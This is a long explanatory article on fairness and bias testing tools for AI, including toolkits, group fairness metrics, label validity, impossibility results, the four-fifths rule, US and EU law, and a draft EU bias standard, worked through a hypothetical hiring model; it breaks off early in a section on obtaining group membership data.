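# Fairness and bias testing tools for AI: what they can establish, and how they feed impact assessment and audit

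## What fairness tools do and which processes they serve

Fairness tools, or fairness toolkits, are software packages that measure how differently a dataset, or a model trained on it, treats groups of people, such as women and men. Many also include methods for reducing those differences. Most of the tools are free Python libraries. Companies and public bodies can run them on models that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues observed in *humancompatible.detect* (2025) that more and more regulations and technical standards call for such tests.

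An employer that gets more applications than its recruiters can read might use a model to choose whom to interview. The target is what the employer wants to know, whether an applicant could do the job well, which no database records. The employer does have old applications, each with a recruiter's verdict of suitable or unsuitable. This verdict is the label, the recorded value that stands for the target. The model learns from these records to give every applicant a score, here from 0 to 1, and the employer picks a threshold, say 0.6, above which an applicant gets an interview.

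To test the model, a data scientist runs it on old applications that were not used to train it, then gives the toolkit a table with one row per applicant. Aequitas, one of the older toolkits, requires only the label, the model's output, and at least one column for the group each person belongs to, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The toolkit does not need the applications or the model itself.

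It then counts, for each group, the four possible outcomes of a yes/no prediction, and divides the counts by one another. With invented figures for 600 men and 400 women, the output would look like this:

| Quantity | How to compute it | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | suitable, selected | 240 | 104 |
| False negatives (FN) | suitable, rejected | 60 | 56 |
| False positives (FP) | unsuitable, selected | 60 | 24 |
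| True negatives (TN) | unsuitable, rejected | 240 | 216 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone in the group | 50% | 40% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 65% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 81% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone in the group | 80% | 80% |

The impact ratio is 0.64, which is the women's selection rate divided by that of men, the most selected group. A suitable man has an 80% chance of an interview, and a suitable woman has a 65% chance. But the model is equally accurate for women and men, so an employer that looked only at accuracy would report no difference. Women selected for an interview are also about as likely to be suitable as the men selected. Before running the test, somebody has to decide which of these rates should match.

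In the table, "suitable" means only that a recruiter once judged the person suitable. If recruiters underrated women, every figure except the selection rate is affected by that error. The figures also apply to only one threshold. If the employer lowers it, people move from the rejected rows to the selected ones, and the true and false positive rates rise or stay the same.

### Three things people call bias

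The employer's model is biased in the sense that toolkits use. *Pre-training Data Bias*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, defines bias as an "imbalance" across groups in the training data or in the model's predictions. The difference between selection rates of 32% and 50% is an imbalance that can be found with arithmetic alone.

Most people use "bias" in a stronger sense, to mean an unfair outcome, and arithmetic alone cannot establish that. If the recruiters judged suitability accurately, some people would accept a gap in selection rates that matches a gap in suitability, though they might still object that suitable women do worse than suitable men. If the recruiters were prejudiced, the gap between suitable women and suitable men is probably larger than the table shows, because some suitable women were recorded as "unsuitable". The table is the same in both cases.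 IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes machine learning as by nature "a form of statistical discrimination" that becomes objectionable when it gives privileged groups a systematic advantage over unprivileged ones. The data does not record which groups are privileged, so someone has to make that judgement.

Unlawful discrimination is different again, because it is a finding under a particular law. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias* says that legal concepts of fairness may be hard to capture. Its example is the American concept of disparate impact, in which a group suffers an adverse effect even though the approach looks fair. A low impact ratio is evidence of such an effect, but a US employer can still defend the selection method as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the ratio is 1.0, meaning that women as a whole do as well as men, a woman whom the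 employer rejects because of her sex may have a claim.

A fairness tool measures only the statistical difference. Matilla and colleagues note that regulations and standards demand tests for bias "without any clear agreement on the precise definition". An employer can therefore run a test, find a small difference on one measure and announce that its model is free of bias. Readers will take this to mean that the model is fair or lawful, which the test did not assess.

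### The main tools

IBM released AI Fairness 360 in September 2018. According to IBM Research, it differed from earlier open-source projects in its emphasis on mitigation, which means changing the data, the training or the decision thresholds to shrink a measured difference. The first version had nine mitigation algorithms. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) counts more than 70 measures in the toolkit. It had the most stars on the code-hosting site GitHub among the libraries examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025). Version 0.6.1, which piwheels' *aif360* page dates to April 2024, was still the newest version on PyPI in October 2026.

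Fairlearn, Microsoft's counterpart, is more actively maintained. The piwheels page for *fairlearn* lists versions from June 2018 to 0.14.0, released on 7 June 2026. Fairlearn too measures and mitigates bias. Its user guide covers user-defined measures, intersecting groups (such as older women), and confidence intervals, which indicate how far a rate might be off by chance.

Aequitas also dates from 2018 and comes from Data Science for Social Good. At first it only measured bias. Version 1.0.0, which Snyk's *aequitas* page dates to January 2024, added mitigation methods, and *Aequitas Flow* (2024) describes the extension. One of these methods sets a separate threshold for each group so that, for instance, every group has a false positive rate of 10%. Version 1.0.0 was still the latest release in May 2026. In August 2025, *Applications and Challenges* still classified Aequitas as a detection-only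 tool, so such classifications are worth checking against the current release.

Amazon SageMaker Clarify is a commercial service inside Amazon's cloud platform. Webber (2020) presented it in December 2020 in *Dive into Bias Metrics and Model Explainability with Amazon SageMaker Clarify*. Clarify computes bias measures on the raw data before training and on the predictions afterwards, and can keep checking a model in use. AWS's *Clarify availability change* announced that the service would take no new customers from 30 July 2026, though existing customers can continue to use it, and that AWS plans no new features.

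The same notice describes Clarify's bias metrics as "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency." They are published formulas that take label counts and the four outcomes as inputs, and customers can reproduce them in a few lines of their own code. Anyone could work out the employer's table above in a spreadsheet.

Mim found that only 20 of 62 open-source fairness repositories were active. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, cite evaluations that found broken dependencies and thin documentation, and add that most tools handle only narrow problems such as yes/no classification. These problems make the software harder to use, but a true positive rate from an abandoned library is as good as one from a new library, provided the code still runs correctly. Losing the record of a test is more serious. AWS advises customers to keep their old Clarify reports if they need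 them for compliance or audit. This is sound advice for users of any tool, because a person who checks the employer's result three years later will want the data, formula and software version behind it.

All of these toolkits can compare groups that the user names in advance, and a few can also search for the group that fares worst. In humancompatible.detect, a Python toolkit by Matilla and colleagues, the user lists the protected characteristics (attributes such as race or age on which law or policy forbids discrimination) and the software searches their combinations. The toolkit's demonstration uses invented data in which all races do equally well, as do all age bands. The search still returned one subgroup, people of the "Blue" race aged 0 to 18, whose share of the people with good outcomes differed by 11 percentage points from its share of the people with bad outcomes. According to the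 developers' own comparison, Fairlearn cannot run such a search, and AI Fairness 360 has only one method for it. Searching is hard because there can be so many combinations. US census data can yield more than five billion subgroups if one protects every value of every attribute that California's consumer privacy law lists.

Language models need other tools, because free text does not divide readily into true and false positives. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library from the American health company CVS Health that tests a model in one particular use. According to PyPI's *LangFair* page, users supply prompts from their own application, and the library collects multiple responses to each, conventionally 25 for toxicity tests. It scores them for toxicity and stereotypes. It can also produce male and female versions of the same prompts and compare the responses,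 which would suit our employer if it used a language model to summarise candidates. The latest version, 0.8.0, came out in January 2026 according to pepy.tech's *langfair* page, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded work on the code as late as September.

FairLMs is the newest of the group. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) describes 33 measures, 14 mitigation components, and 14 diagnostics that examine the test dataset or the scoring instrument rather than the language model. The diagnostics are included because a bad test can produce a bias score by itself. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0 (September 2026) warns that the gaps the toolkit reports between groups' average scores are neither a causal claim nor a "fairness pass/fail rule".

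Some products called fairness tools may be useful but don't measure differences between groups, so they would not have produced the employer's 0.64. Deon, one of Mim's examples, adds an ethics checklist to a software project. Bita, the assistant that Johnson and colleagues built, checks a tester's plan for people it leaves out. In a plan for testing a sign-language translator, it flagged the absence of older signers. UnBias-Plus, which the Vector Institute (2026) in Canada released in June, finds and rewrites biased wording in documents and training data.

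### Impact assessment and audit

A result such as 0.64 has an effect only if someone acts on it, and organisations have two main processes for doing so. An impact assessment is a documented process for identifying whom a system may affect and how, and for deciding whether to use it and on what conditions. An audit is an examination of the system against stated criteria by someone able to report that it fails them. A test by the employer's data scientist is therefore not an audit if the data scientist cannot tell management that the model has failed.

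Writers use "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research institute) and the charity DataKind UK, found that the two terms covered four practices. "Audit" could mean a bias audit or a regulatory inspection, and "impact assessment" could mean an algorithmic risk assessment or an algorithmic impact evaluation. The report is less explicit about what power goes with each practice, but most of this can be inferred from who does the work.

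| Practice | Who does it | When | What they can see | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | After deployment | Usually inputs and outputs only | Publicity |
| Regulatory inspection | Regulators, audit and compliance professionals | After deployment, possibly repeated | Potentially code, data, documents, staff and working practices | Legal powers for a regulator; an adverse report for a hired auditor |
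| Algorithmic risk assessment | Those who build or commission the system | Before deployment, possibly continuing | Internal details | Can change the system or drop it |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | Effects on a population, often with some data from the system | Recommendations |

The bias audit is the process most similar to running a fairness toolkit. It tests one hypothesis about a system, such as whether its errors differ by race. The Ada Lovelace Institute's example is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. The researchers had no authority over the companies, but a year later all three had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between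 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Publicity can evidently be enough to prompt improvements, at least when the audit names the products and compares competitors. But the Institute also warns that a system with a clean result on gender may still discriminate in other ways or cause other harms.

The company that built the hiring model (its provider) or the employer that uses it (the deployer) could run the same kind of audit. Either would see more than an outsider does, but would be assessing its own work.

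A regulatory inspection may include a bias audit, but it covers the whole system and the organisation around it. For the employer, that would include how recruiters use the scores, such as whether they ever overrule the model and for which candidates. Inspectors need either the deployer's cooperation or the legal power to inspect without it. In 2020 the Institute found few examples of these inspections in practice and no developed method for regulators. Several jurisdictions have since written audit duties into law.

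Risk assessment comes early enough to stop a system before it affects anyone. Canada's federal government has required a risk assessment for automated decision systems since April 2020, using an online questionnaire about the motives for the project, what is at stake in the decisions and how vulnerable the people concerned are. No toolkit can supply the answers, which determine the level of risk and the requirements that follow from it. The Institute found little evidence that such assessments change what organisations do, and it also found open questions about whether anyone has to act on them.

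An impact evaluation examines how a system affected people, which neither a toolkit nor a questionnaire can show. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a model to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Stanford researchers later compared outcomes before and after and found that decisions to investigate had become moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less so, with no large or consistent differences between racial or ethnic groups. Other reviews of the tool reached different conclusions, and critics worried that the evaluation lent legitimacy to wider use of such models. Evaluators also cannot force anyone to act on their findings. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then, according to the Institute, acted against some of its recommendations.

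Our employer has an impact ratio of 0.64 and must decide what to do. It might hold the model back while someone looks for the cause, adjust the threshold, or ask the provider for a different model. It may eventually have to assure a regulator that the screening is lawful, or tell a rejected applicant that it treated her fairly. The practical question is which of these the test result can support alone, and which need a process around it.

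## Deciding what to measure before any test is run

How much the employer can conclude from its impact ratio of 0.64 depends on choices that somebody made before the test, perhaps without noticing. A sensible order is to define the decision and the people it affects, then the target, the groups, the measure, and the size of difference to tolerate. Data scientists who open the toolkit first can easily reverse this order, taking whatever measures the software prints and whatever groups the database records, and only then asking what the numbers mean for applicants.

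### The decision and the people it affects

A toolkit user has to specify which outcome is favourable, and that depends on what the organisation does with the score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) discusses scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Pennsylvania and Virginia allow judges to use such scores in sentencing, where a high score can bring a stricter penalty. The US federal courts use another score, the PCRA, to help officials decide who should get support to avoid reoffending. A wrongly high score takes away some of a defendant's liberty when used in sentencing, but gives someone help he did not need when used to allocate support. The formula for the false positive rate is the same in both cases, but a ten-point difference between groups is far more serious in sentencing.

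The decision about what to measure may also start before the model exists. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job advertisements on Facebook. The advertisers had not targeted either sex, but in France Facebook's algorithm showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the delivery discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested.

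If our employer recruits mechanics this way, few women will apply. A test of the screening model on past applications cannot detect this, because the women who never saw the advertisement are not in the table. The employer could get a ratio of 1.0 from the screening model and still have hardly any women to interview.

### Whether the label measures the target

The employer wants to predict who could do the job well, but has only recruiters' verdicts to learn from. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea of construct validity, from the social sciences, to this problem. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, so researchers have to infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurement captures that quality. Jacobs and Wallach treat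 validity as a matter of degree that researchers gather evidence for, and several of the kinds of evidence they describe would work as checks on a label.

One check is whether the label covers the whole quality and nothing else. A recruiter's verdict partly reflects ability, but also how well the applicant writes a CV and what the recruiter likes. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score whose developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records leave out crimes that led to no arrest and include wrongful arrests.

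The employer can also compare the label with another measure of the same quality, such as supervisors' ratings of the people it hired. This helps only if the second measure does not share the faults of the first. Two reoffending scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree, and so will two recruiters with the same prejudice. In hiring, the comparison also leaves out suitable people whom recruiters turned down, because they never got a supervisor's rating.

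A more basic check is whether the measurement stays the same when the quality being measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whom a model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The employer could show recruiters some of the same applications again after a few months. If many verdicts change, the model has been trained partly on noise.

The standard example of a label that failed is from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems used to find patients for programmes of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The target was medical need, and the label was the patient's total health care cost in the following year, which is easy to get from insurance claims. The model did not use race as an input.

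The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital to their diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The difference arose because the model's label was cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, which the researchers attribute to barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

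A health system that gave a toolkit only each patient's race, score and later cost could easily have missed this. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so scores corresponded to roughly the same cost for both races. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading, because it would have made White patients look like the disadvantaged group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients.

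Jacobs and Wallach treat the low Black share, roughly 18%, as a warning sign in itself, given how much worse the health of Black Americans is. This is right, but only somebody who already has health in mind would see it that way. The problem appears in the numbers once a measure of health is in the table next to cost, and a toolkit cannot supply a column that nobody has collected. Better record-keeping would not have helped either, because an accurately recorded cost is still not a need. (Labels that are wrong by their own standard are a separate problem, which belongs to testing the data.)

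Obermeyer and colleagues report that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation and does not measure the effect of a better label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They used patients' actual health during the year, which is not available when a model makes its predictions.

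To see what a different label would do, they trained three new models in the same way and looked at the 3% of patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
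| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, though the effect was smaller than in the simulation. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients fell by 84%.

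Human review had not solved the problem. Doctors saw information on every patient scoring above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores.

### The groups

The law provides a starting list of groups. Title VII, the employment part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list, which includes age, disability, sexual orientation, genetic features and property. The employer should add any other group that the decision puts at risk. If the model marks down gaps in a CV, for instance, people who have been ill or have cared for relatives will probably do badly.

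The employer must also decide how finely to divide people. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who identified as Black with patients who identified only as White, and acknowledge that this ruled out studying people with several racial or ethnic identities. A broad category such as "Asian" can combine one nationality that the model favours with another that it rejects, and the average may look fine. Very narrow categories make selection rates unstable. In a group of twelve, one more interview raises the rate by about eight percentage points. Jacobs and Wallach add that race and gender are constructs whose meanings vary between cultures and over time, so a drop-down list on an application form also has validity problems.

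An employer that chooses its groups after seeing the results can leave out the one that fares worst. Even an employer acting in good faith can mistake chance for bias, because a few of the thousands of possible subgroups will show large gaps by chance alone.

### The measure

Toolkits offer dozens of measures, but most are variations on a few ideas. Each measure below compares one or two quantities between groups, and a model is fair by that measure if each quantity is the same across groups.

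| Measure | Quantity that must be equal in every group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share selected, among everyone | Statistical parity, demographic parity |
| Equal true positive rates | Share selected, among people who have the quality | Equal opportunity |
| Equal error rates | True positive rate and false positive rate, both | Equalised odds, error rate balance |
| Equal precision | Share who have the quality, among people selected | Predictive parity |
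| Calibration | Share who have the quality, among people with the same score | Absence of predictive bias |

Calibration resembles equal precision but applies to each score separately, while precision covers everyone above the threshold together. A score can therefore be calibrated and still give unequal precision. Suppose that the men above our employer's threshold of 0.6 mostly score around 0.9, and the women around 0.65. If 90% of the men who score 0.9 are suitable, and 65% of the women who score 0.65, any given score may indicate the same chance of being suitable for both sexes, yet precision is much higher for men.

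All five are forms of group fairness, and a model can satisfy any one of them while treating particular people badly. For example, an employer could equalize selection rates by interviewing the best half of the men and a random half of the women. Individual fairness rules this out by requiring a model to treat similar people similarly, but someone has to decide who is similar. For the hiring model, they would have to decide whether five years in a job is equivalent to three years and a degree. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who set out the idea of individual fairness, suggested using the best approximation of similarity that society could agree on. Jacobs and Wallach reply that this wording obscures how hard it is to make the assumptions behind a similarity metric explicit and test them.

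Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals. A model is counterfactually fair to a woman if she would have got the same result had she been a man, with everything that follows from her sex changed accordingly. As a man, she might have had a different first job and no career break, so those entries in her application would have to change too. A tester therefore needs a causal model of how sex affects each input, and the data cannot fully confirm such a model. Changing only the name or the pronouns is easier and still useful, but it can only show whether those words affect the result.

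### Why the measures conflict

A hypothetical model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 50% are suitable, and in group B, 20% are. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it meets the standard of equal error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and selected | 400 | 160 |
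| Unsuitable and selected | 50 | 80 |
| All selected | 450 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

The impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53. Among the people selected, one in three from group B is unsuitable, compared with one in nine from group A. An interviewer who noticed this might start to distrust candidates from group B, even though the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups.

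Correcting one measure makes another worse. If the model selected 450 people from group B, as it does from group A, at least 250 of them would be unsuitable, since group B has only 200 suitable people, and precision could not exceed 44%. To reach a precision of 89% in group B with the same true positive rate, the model could select only 20 unsuitable people there instead of 80. The false positive rate in group B would then be 2.5%, a quarter of that in group A, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.40.

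Chouldechova showed that this follows from an identity. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision (short for positive predictive value). In any group, correctly selected people make up p × TPR of the total and wrongly selected people make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

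Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group B this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%, as in the example. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both claims were correct. In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had reoffended. Because these rates differed, equally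 reliable ratings made unequal error rates unavoidable. But the records count people as having reoffended if the police arrested them again. If policing is heavier in Black neighbourhoods, some of the difference in reoffending rates, and therefore some of the conflict between the two fairness measures, comes from errors in the labels.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, without any threshold. It requires scores to be calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the quality. It also requires the average score of suitable people, x, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of unsuitable people, y. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Unless x is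 1 and y is 0, only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate.

This leaves equal base rates and perfect prediction as the two exceptions. The result holds for any method of producing the scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies to human decision-makers too. Chouldechova's identity allows a further exception for yes/no decisions. If the model never selects an unsuitable person, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the true positive rates can be equal at any level. Such a model might still miss most suitable people.

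An organisation may not need every measure to be equal across groups. The identity allows equal precision and equal true positive rates if false positive rates can differ. An employer that mainly wants to give suitable people the same chance and send interviewers equally reliable recommendations could in principle do both.

It usually doesn't need exact equality either. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) replaces strict equations with tolerances. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, as in our employer's data, and a model has a true positive rate of 80% in both and false positive rates of 18% and 15%. Its precision would be 82% and 78%. These three measures would differ by no more than four points between the groups, and the impact ratio would be 0.84. Such a model is mathematically possible, though it may not be achievable with the employer's data.

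The fairness conditions become harder to meet together as base rates move apart. With base rates of 50% for group A and 20% for group B, halving group B's false positive rate to 5% would still leave its precision at 80%, against 89% for group A. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately meet all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise found that the impossibility "degrades smoothly" as the constraints loosen.

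*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a simple lower limit for calibrated scores. The groups' average scores must differ by at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the model's average error, either among suitable people or among unsuitable ones. The average error is the average distance between a person's score and the true answer of 0 or 1. If it is 0.3, the limit is 3 points for base rates of 50% and 40%, and 9 points for 50% and 20%. An organisation can therefore estimate before testing whether the combination of measures it wants is out of reach.

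When fairness measures conflict, choosing between them is an ethical decision. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute held different views of what fairness is, and that putting the disagreement in mathematical terms hid it from the people with most at stake. Asking who is harmed by each kind of error, and how much, helps with the choice. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the races is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants, those who would not have reoffended serve 2.4 months longer on average than their white counterparts, even if the ratings are equally precise for both groups.

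For the hiring model, the most serious error is probably rejecting a suitable applicant, which favours equal true positive rates. If the employer passes scores to recruiters, it also has a reason to want calibration, because without it, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, recruiters have an incentive to read the same score differently for women and men. If the employer distrusts its label, it can compare selection rates, which do not depend on the label.

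### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, issued the guidelines with other agencies in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's ratio of 0.64 is below 0.8, as is the 0.53 in the example above.

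The rule was a practical aid for deciding which cases to look into. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 may still have broken the law, because the Guidelines accept that a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. (Tests of statistical significance assess whether chance could explain the gap.) But an employer with a poor ratio may be able to justify it. Today's General Counsel's *DOJ Memo Questions Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Discrimination Theory* gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it.

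The rule works badly as a general standard of fairness. If 98% of men and 90% of women get through a first screening, the ratio is 0.92, which passes, yet the screening rejects women five times as often as men. If 1% of men and 0.7% of women get through, the ratio is 0.7, which fails, although the difference is only three people in a thousand. The calculation also ignores who was suitable. In the health case, it would have flagged White patients as the disadvantaged group. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, so the 80% figure has no official standing for either, even in the United States.

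### American and European law

The rule rests on the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. But in April 2025, Executive Order 14281 rejected disparate-impact liability, and according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led both the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory.

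On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further and published an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, because they push employers towards racial discrimination to avoid unequal results. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while people who sue must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. A fairness toolkit could help a claimant identify that alternative by comparing one model or threshold with another, if the claimant could get the data.

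The DOJ opinion is not a court ruling and does not change Title VII. Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that private claimants can still sue for disparate impact. Law firms and legal publishers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies.

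The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, though according to its summary of the plan, other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Another article in the National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

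Bloomberg Government found that the opinion complicated employers' decisions about whether to continue testing. The case for continuing seems strong, since a rejected applicant can still sue, and the employer will want to know its ratio before she does. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, gives another reason in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This is the question of construct validity again, and an employer has a commercial interest in the answer whatever the government enforces.

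EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. Statistics can help prove the disadvantage, but courts look at the circumstances, and no single ratio is decisive either way. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. "Necessary" is also a much stricter test than "useful", the word used in the American opinion. A company that screens applicants in both the US and the EU cannot assume that a result of 0.81 protects it in the EU.

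### The draft European standard

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and its Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias but does not specify a measure or a tolerance. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but the one for bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, dates the draft to November 2026. It says the standard covers the assessment and treatment of bias, including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. This wording lets companies decide much of what counts as unwanted bias, though the draft requires them to explain their decisions.

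According to Napolitano, the draft asks the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the Charter. The provider must then choose and justify a measure for each risk, and fix its tolerances before testing. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once. It also puts the burden on the provider to show that a system is acceptable, so a test on thirty women that merely failed to find a gap would presumably not be enough.

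Our employer's results show why the measure and the tolerance have to be set before testing. Its model had equal accuracy for men and women and nearly equal precision (80% and 81%), but true positive rates of 80% and 65%. A provider that saw these figures before choosing a measure could pick precision, give a respectable reason for it, and pass. It could also decide that a 15-point difference was tolerable. If it had already recorded its choices in a profile like the invented one below, either change would be visible.

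| Choice | Entry | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who gets an interview, at a threshold of 0.6 | Rejection at this stage ends the application |
| Target and label | Ability to do the job; recruiters' past verdicts | No better record exists; compare with supervisors' ratings of people hired |
| Groups | Sex, age band, ethnicity, disability | Article 21, and complaints from past applicants |
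| Main measure and tolerance | True positive rate, within 5 points | The main harm is that a suitable person loses an interview |
| Second measure and tolerance | Impact ratio of at least 0.8; investigate anything lower | Does not depend on the recruiters' verdicts |

The 5-point figure is a judgement, and somebody with authority over the system should approve it as part of the impact assessment. A provider could still set it generously. Napolitano's main complaint is that outsiders will not be able to tell, because the profile stays between the provider and the authorities, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The draft also requires testing only for the data and the system's output, and recommends it for real-world outcomes. Under these rules, a provider could take a health model like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, test it against later costs,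 document everything properly, and never find out which patients were sick.

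## Finding out which group each person belongs to

Many organisations do not have data on which group each person belongs to, which these tests need. *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) includes this among the common obstacles that auditors have described to researchers. The employer's profile, for example, lists sex, age band, ethnicity and disability. If its application form asks only for a name, an address and a date of birth, a toolkit can compare only age bands.

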